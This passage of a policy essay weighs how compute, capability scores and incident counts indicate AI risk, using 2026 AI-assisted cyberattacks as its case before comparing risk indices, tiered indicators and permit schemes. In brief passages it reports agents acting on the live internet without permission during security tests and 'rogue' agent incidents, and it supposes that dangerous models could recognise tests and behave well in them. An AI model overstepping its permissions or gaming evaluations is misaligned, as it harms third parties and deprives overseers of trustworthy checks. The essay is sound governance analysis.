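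The network in the institute's test had automatic security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and respond, so the test left out the skill of avoiding detection. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52 percent on detection-avoidance tasks compared with 51 percent. The difference between the two models might therefore be smaller against a company with an alert security team.

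The institute also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers. OpenAI reports that, in a test of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The more capable model may therefore have been harder for an ordinary customer to misuse. But a criminal can keep trying, and if ten attempts on Astra were independent, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeded, unless OpenAI blocked the account first.

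The result could also understate the danger, and the institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Tests that caused incidents

Some of the year's incidents happened during capability tests. On July 28 the AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet without permission and targeted real people and organisations. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some involved GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means.

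An incident count for the summer of 2026 partly measures how much testing people did. A government that doubled its testing without improving its containment could expect about twice as many incidents from testing, even if criminals were no more active.

### Incidents that came to light late

The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government count of AI incidents at the end of August would therefore have missed one involving the country's health data. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

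Long delays can also create a false trend. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. If a case typically takes four months to become public, most of September's cases would still have been unpublished in October, and a chart of cases by month would show a large improvement since spring even if the agents were behaving no better.

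British officials were watching for a rise in attacks but still recognised it late. In September and again in early November, Martin reported that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements may all be correct, because if criminals had started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total stayed the same.

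### Which AI was to blame

The NCSC's account suggests that the autumn's attacks stemmed from programs that direct an AI model through an attack, rather than from the powerful models released since April. Security specialists had designed these programs to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The programs exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no ability that they typically lacked, but they worked faster than people and cost little to run. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

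The UK's hardest network tests whether a model can invent a new way into a well-defended company, but the attacks that increased used old methods on badly defended companies. So the high scores suggested that cyberattacks would increase, and they did, but perhaps for a different reason. Compute would have been no better a guide, because a program that directs an existing model needs no training run of its own.

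The November outages are an even harder case. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

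The National Security Agency's outage was indirectly connected to AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The AI had done what its users wanted, and the harm came from hurried defensive work. The outage counts as an AI incident if the definition includes any event to which AI contributed, but under a narrower definition it is an ordinary IT failure.

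### Why one year cannot settle the order

Capability scores provided a public warning by April at the latest, seven months before the NCSC reported a rise in attacks. Incident reports confirmed that AI agents had entered real systems, but usually months later. The public guess about Mythos Preview's compute did not indicate a change.

This order may not hold for other risks. Hacking is unusually easy to test, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. No comparable test existed for the harm that companion chatbots have done to teenagers, and news reports and lawsuits were much more informative. Compute also could not be judged fairly, because the public had no official figure.

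A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and software makers spent the following months repairing flaws. If those repairs prevented a wave of attacks, the April scores were accurate about the danger, even though the lack of attacks over the summer made them look exaggerated. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

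The timing is also weak evidence of a connection. Hacking scores jumped in February, April and September, so a rise in attacks at almost any point in the year would have come within a few months of a jump, even if the two were unrelated.

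## Whether several indicators can replace one common unit

Compute, capability scores and incident counts each missed something about cyberattacks in 2026, so they might work better together. Doctors combine a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol into one estimate of heart attack risk, and they can test their formula on the records of thousands of earlier patients. But nobody can test a formula for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened.

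### A different decision for each measure

The easiest way to combine the measures is to use each one for a different decision. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute to choose which models to examine, capability tests to decide which of those need more safeguards, and risk estimates to help decide which capability scores are too high.

Nobody has to add operations to test scores in this arrangement, because compute and capability each only have to answer a yes-or-no question.

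Estimating risks in a common unit makes it possible to set consistent thresholds for different indicators. Suppose a company adds safeguards when a model scores above 60 percent on either a hacking test or a biology test. A score of 60 percent might indicate far more danger on the biology test. If the company could estimate both risks in expected deaths per year, it could set the two thresholds at the same level of risk.

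Estimates in one unit can also be added. American rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and the blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones.

Using the measures in stages, by testing only models above a compute threshold, saves work but misses more of the dangerous ones. Suppose 80 percent of dangerous models are above the threshold, and testers recognise 80 percent of the dangerous models they examine. If the errors are unrelated, the regulator catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Testing every model would catch 80 percent but take much more work. Requiring safeguards for every model that either exceeded the threshold or was judged dangerous in testing would catch 96 percent, but would also burden every harmless model above the threshold.

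Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. Instead, a company might have to notify its board or run more tests when an estimate is high.

### Pairing danger with safeguards

The risk from a capable model also depends on how well its safeguards work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies use a key risk indicator, such as a hacking score, as a proxy for the danger. They would also use a key control indicator, such as the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards, to gauge the protection.

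A company first decides how much risk it will tolerate. That tolerance then determines how good its safeguards must be for any given danger score. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The company must then meet a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year.

The calculation behind such a rule might look like this, with invented numbers. Criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to misuse the model, and each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 2 percent chance of causing the damage:

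yearly risk ≈ 20 × 0.02 × share of attempts that get through

If criminals make 20 attempts a year, the safeguards can let through at most one in 40 to keep the risk below 1 percent. If the next model doubles the chance of damage per attempt, the limit becomes one in 80. But if criminals make 100 attempts a year, a company that lets through one in 40 meets its own standard while running a risk of about 5 percent.

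Experts would have to supply many of these numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a crime group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. They admit that such links between capability and risk are still hard to establish.

Few companies have tried to put numbers on their risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds on risk indicators. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. No company scored above 10 percent for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick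 the model.

Some companies have put numbers on the harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how good the safeguards have to be.

Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written down, and Anthropic replaced its plan in February 2026, after the review. Their organisation, SaferAI, also developed the framework behind the criteria and helped the Emirati company G42 write its plan, which came third. The plans are public, so anyone can still check that they contain almost no numbers.

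### What an average can hide

A composite index puts several indicators on the same scale and averages them. In this invented example, each indicator runs from 0 to 100, and higher means more dangerous.

| | Compute | Hacking test | Incidents | Average | Average with hacking counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 30 | 80 | 22 | 44 | 53 |

Model A looks more dangerous if all three indicators count equally, but Model B does if hacking counts twice, even though neither model has changed. Someone worried about hacking would choose the second set of weights, and so would Model A's developer, because it makes A look less dangerous than B.

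The choice of scale has a similar effect. If 10²⁴ FLOP scores 0 and 10²⁷ scores 100, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores about 67 on a logarithmic scale but only about 10 on a linear one.

An average also lets good scores offset a bad one. A model that scores 99 on a biological weapons test and 0 on two other tests averages 33, the same as a model that scores 33 on all three. The first might help someone start an epidemic even if it is bad at hacking. A regulator could use each model's worst score instead, but then A in the table would look more dangerous than B purely because of its compute.

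The same problems affect a real index, in which Stelling and colleagues scored four parts of each company's plan and averaged the scores with equal weights. Higher scores are better. Meta got 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but if the safeguards score had counted twice, Google DeepMind would have led by 21.8 to 21.0. xAI and NVIDIA both got 16 percent overall, although xAI scored 5 percent on safeguards and NVIDIA 14. On another index, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind got 20 percent and Meta 5. The results differ partly because AI Lab Watch covers more than written plans.

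The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids arbitrary weights because Epoch AI fits it to test scores. An index of danger would have to be fitted to records of harm. That might be possible one day for fraud, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to use.

### The oil industry's four tiers

After the Texas City explosion, the American oil industry adopted a set of indicators that it never adds together. The American Petroleum Institute's standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, sorts them into four tiers.

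| Tier | What companies track | Who defines it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious events, such as a fire that costs the company at least $100,000 | The standard | The public |
| 2 | Lesser events, such as a fire that costs $2,500 to $100,000 | The standard | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as pressure above a safe limit | Each company | Staff |
| 4 | Safety management, such as whether inspections happen on time | Each company | Staff |

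Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, explained that the top two tiers have fixed definitions because outsiders can compare companies only if everyone counts the same events. Refineries and chemical plants differ too much for one list of early warnings to suit them all, so each company chooses its own for the lower two tiers, though it must use all four tiers.

For the top two tiers, companies also adjust for exposure:

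rate = events ÷ hours worked × 200,000

A site with three serious events in 1.5 million working hours has a rate of 0.4 per 200,000 hours, which is the time 100 people work in a year.

Managers can learn from the tiers without adding them together. AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* explains that a rise in minor events may mean that a serious one is coming. A single total would hide cases where inspections are all on time but pressure keeps exceeding its limit, which may mean that the inspections are poor or cover the wrong equipment.

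Tier 1 events share a limited common unit. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) gives each event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, including injuries, fire damage and harm to the environment. A worker's death scores 9 points, and a fire that costs $100,000 scores 1, so nine such fires that hurt nobody equal one death. The deaths of two workers and the deaths of 15 both score 27, the maximum for that category. These values may be acceptable for tracking a company's safety record, but it would be wrong to let companies trade the points.

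Definitions fixed by a standard can still be revised. The 2021 revision moved large outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate acids. CCPS acknowledges that this may lower the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled. Because such changes can affect the count, it matters who sits on the committee. According to a list of members that Keim showed, the three unions had withdrawn in August 2009, eight months before the standard was published.

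An AI version could use common definitions for serious and lesser incidents and let each company choose how to track blocked attacks and overdue tests. It would work best for harms whose milder forms are frequent and have the same causes as the severe ones.

### Permits with a risk multiplier

In early 2026, Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed combining compute and safety tests in one tradable unit. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits, which companies could trade. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier that was lower for better safeguards and less risk of misuse:

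permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose a careless company has a multiplier of 2 and a careful one has 0.5. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 2 × 10²⁶ permits at the careless company and 0.5 × 10²⁶ at the careful one. If the careless company cancels its run and sells its permits to the careful company, the careful company can do four runs of the same size. The number of permits in use stays the same, and so does the risk if the multipliers are right.

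If the evaluators were wrong and the careful company's multiplier should also have been 2, its four runs would carry four times the risk of the run they replaced, even though both companies obeyed the cap.

The market could make such mistakes worse. A permit is worth most to a company whose multiplier is too low, because that company can do the most training per permit. Trading would therefore tend to move compute towards companies whose risk the evaluators underestimated.

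Measuring compute precisely doesn't help much. If auditors know a run's compute to within 10 percent but evaluators disagree fourfold about the multiplier, the result is uncertain by at least a factor of four. For the permits to represent risk accurately, the multiplier has to equal risk divided by compute:

compute × (risk ÷ compute) = risk

The compute cancels out. An evaluator who could work out the right multiplier would already know the risk.

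Risk multipliers differ between companies, so errors in them don't cancel out in a trade. Carbon markets avoid this problem because any error in the estimated warming per tonne applies equally to every tonne.

Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm" and that permits would need other rules alongside them. He compares the multiplier to the weights in banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. An inexact multiplier could still do some good, because a company that improved its safeguards would need fewer permits, provided evaluators could tell real improvements from cosmetic ones.

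Permits without a multiplier make sense if the aim is to limit compute itself, since a count of chips or operations roughly measures compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan in which countries cap their total production of computing hardware and robots and auction permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in the operations used to run models, to make AI more efficient and accessible.

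### Limiting the risk itself

Another option is to skip the intermediate unit and limit estimated risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors with access to each company estimate its risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and might allow each company a risk of 1 percent a month.

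Probabilities are easy to combine. If three companies each ran a separate 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent

That is an appallingly high risk, but AI Futures Project uses 75 percent as its example of the risk at full speed.

The estimates are again the weak point. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.4 and 2.2 percent, the average is 0.9 percent, so the company passes even though one assessor puts its risk at more than twice the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare events may give only a very broad range. If the range runs from a tenth of the limit to ten times it, the government can't tell whether the company has broken the rule.

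*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) identifies another uncertain number in plans of this kind, the slowest rate at which safety research might progress. A government needs to know this rate if it promises both a ceiling on risk and a latest date for the delay to end. Suppose the next model needs 12 safety advances to stay under the ceiling. The work takes six months at two advances a month, but two years at one every two months. The government can promise a delay of no more than a year only if it can rule out any rate below one advance a month.

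### When a second indicator adds information

Combining indicators reduces error if their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one says nothing about whether another is mistaken. Suppose four estimates of a risk are each typically wrong by 10 points. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the average will typically be wrong by only 5 points. The general formula is:

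error of the average = error of one × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If the correlation between the estimates' errors is 0.5, the average of four estimates is wrong by about 8 points. Even the average of a thousand would be wrong by about 7, because averaging can't remove an error the estimates share.

Shared errors are an even bigger problem for tests meant to catch rare dangers. Suppose three tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, a dangerous model passes all three 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If half of each test's misses have a common cause, such as a developer who sets up every test badly, a dangerous model passes all three about 10 percent of the time, and a fourth test with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

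AI indicators are likely to share errors because many of the figures come from the developer. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a single compliance team preparing a company's report under the EU's code of practice, which covers how the company tests its model, assesses the risks and reports incidents. If the company wants to look safe, or has overlooked a danger, the same error can affect all three.

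Companies also influence the incident count. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's duty to report has important limits. It cites the Australian breach and a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. Both came to light late.

Compute, capability scores and incident counts would be much better evidence if each came from a different party. A cloud provider could report the compute, an outside laboratory could run the tests, and hospitals, banks or police could count the victims. Each source would make mistakes, but for different reasons.

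Hiring outside evaluators isn't enough if the developer chooses what they see. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another with obtaining the material, and others with later steps. An assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. But if the assessors all rely on the same flawed test of the model, their errors will still be correlated.

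Different kinds of indicator may still share errors. A risk estimate based on a hacking score includes any error in that score, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that either is right. Agreement between climate measurements is stronger evidence, because thermometers, satellites and ocean instruments can be wrong for different reasons.

### When indicators disagree

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. That produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so a flagged model has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous.

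The regulator then gives those 135 models a second test, which is just as accurate as the first and makes errors independently of it. About 9 percent of the models that pass the second test are dangerous. Passing it removes most of the concern, but the risk is still higher than the 5 percent the regulator started with.

Suppose dangerous models can recognise the second test and behave well in it, so that 60 percent of them pass instead of 20 percent. A model with one warning and one pass then has a 22 percent chance of being dangerous. Averaging the two results would give the pass as much weight as the warning, although a pass is easier to fake.

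Disagreement between indicators can also show investigators what to check. Suppose a model scores high on hacking tests, but the number of recorded attacks hasn't increased. The model's safeguards may be working, companies may have fixed their software, criminals may not have started using the model yet, or victims may not be reporting attacks. Investigators can test these explanations by trying to get past the safeguards, measuring how quickly companies install security updates, searching criminal forums for hacking tools that use the model, and asking insurers about unpublished claims.

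The regulator may have to act before the answers are known. It makes sense to require more evidence for more burdensome measures. One warning could be enough to order further tests or tighten security, while a long ban on a useful product would need support from independent sources. If the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, waiting for every indicator to show danger is a bad policy, because the incident count may be the last to change.

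### Adding, comparing, capping and trading

The table sets each method against the four uses of a common currency.

| Method | Add risks | Compare risks | Cap the total | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures used in stages | No | Only as above or below a line | No, only limit each model | No |
| Paired risk and safeguard indicators | Yes, if all risks are in one unit | Yes, if the estimates are good | Yes, if the estimates are good | Possibly, within one company |
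| Composite index | Only as points without a fixed meaning | Depends on the weights | Caps the points, perhaps not the risk | Unsafe |
| Risk-weighted permits | Yes, if the multipliers are right | Yes, if the multipliers are right | Yes, if the multipliers are right | Yes, if the multipliers are right |
| Direct risk estimates | Yes, if the estimates are good | Yes, if the estimates are good | Yes, if the estimates are good | In principle |
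| Four tiers | Only within a tier | Yes, for the top two tiers | No | No |

The methods that could replace a common unit require good risk estimates, which nobody can yet reliably make for catastrophes. The stages and the tiers don't require such estimates because they do less than a common unit would.

The idea of trading risks within one company comes from Campos and colleagues, who treat the risk tolerance as a budget. A company could allocate more of it to programming ability, which raises the risk of cyberattacks, and less to something else. The company's estimates would still have to be right, but at least a single organisation could be held responsible for the total.

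A regulator can do a lot without adding up risks or trading them against each other. It can order a test, require better security or delay a release, and each of these is a decision about one model. Lacking a common unit is a bigger problem for governments that want to share out a global limit, because they would have no agreed way to tell whether one country's extra models were offset by another's restraint.

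### An imperfect unit or none

Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". When the EU's carbon market began in 2005, governments issued too many permits, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47 percent.

Others defend compute thresholds on similar grounds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls them imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that need scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute to capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can't cover every danger. Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. Waiting for a perfect measure could mean having no rules in place when the most dangerous models arrive.

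The opposing worry is that a bad unit misdirects effort. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that rules based on a model's traits, such as its training compute, are poorly targeted because much of the risk comes from the software around the model and the compute used to run it. The paper adds that letting an agency update the criteria might not solve the problem.

A measure can do damage even if it makes people work harder. Suppose a company divides 100 hours of safety work equally between two dangers, and a regulator then introduces a rule that measures only one of them. The company increases its safety work to 120 hours but spends 100 of them on the measured danger, which leaves 20 hours for the other instead of 50. If the unmeasured danger is the more serious one, the company may be less safe than before. Something similar happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where bonuses rewarded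 fewer injuries while leaks increased.

The carbon market is also weaker support for compute permits than it first appears. Regulators issued too many carbon permits at first, but they could correct this by issuing fewer because a tonne of carbon dioxide was already a good unit. If a company's risk multiplier is four times too low, tightening the cap does not correct the multiplier.

An imperfect unit is therefore easiest to justify when a second check follows, as when a compute threshold only selects models for testing. A permit market has no such check when permits are sold, because it is meant to let companies trade them without anyone examining each trade.

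AI Futures Project would start with the cruder measures, such as requiring companies to use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. The government would adjust those shares as capability scores changed, and move to limits on estimated risk once competent assessors existed. AI Futures Project considers risk limits better in principle, but easier for a malicious government to abuse. An official who wanted to punish one company could pressure an assessor to raise its risk estimate, and the bias would be hard to prove, whereas anyone with access to the company's records could check how much of its compute had served customers.
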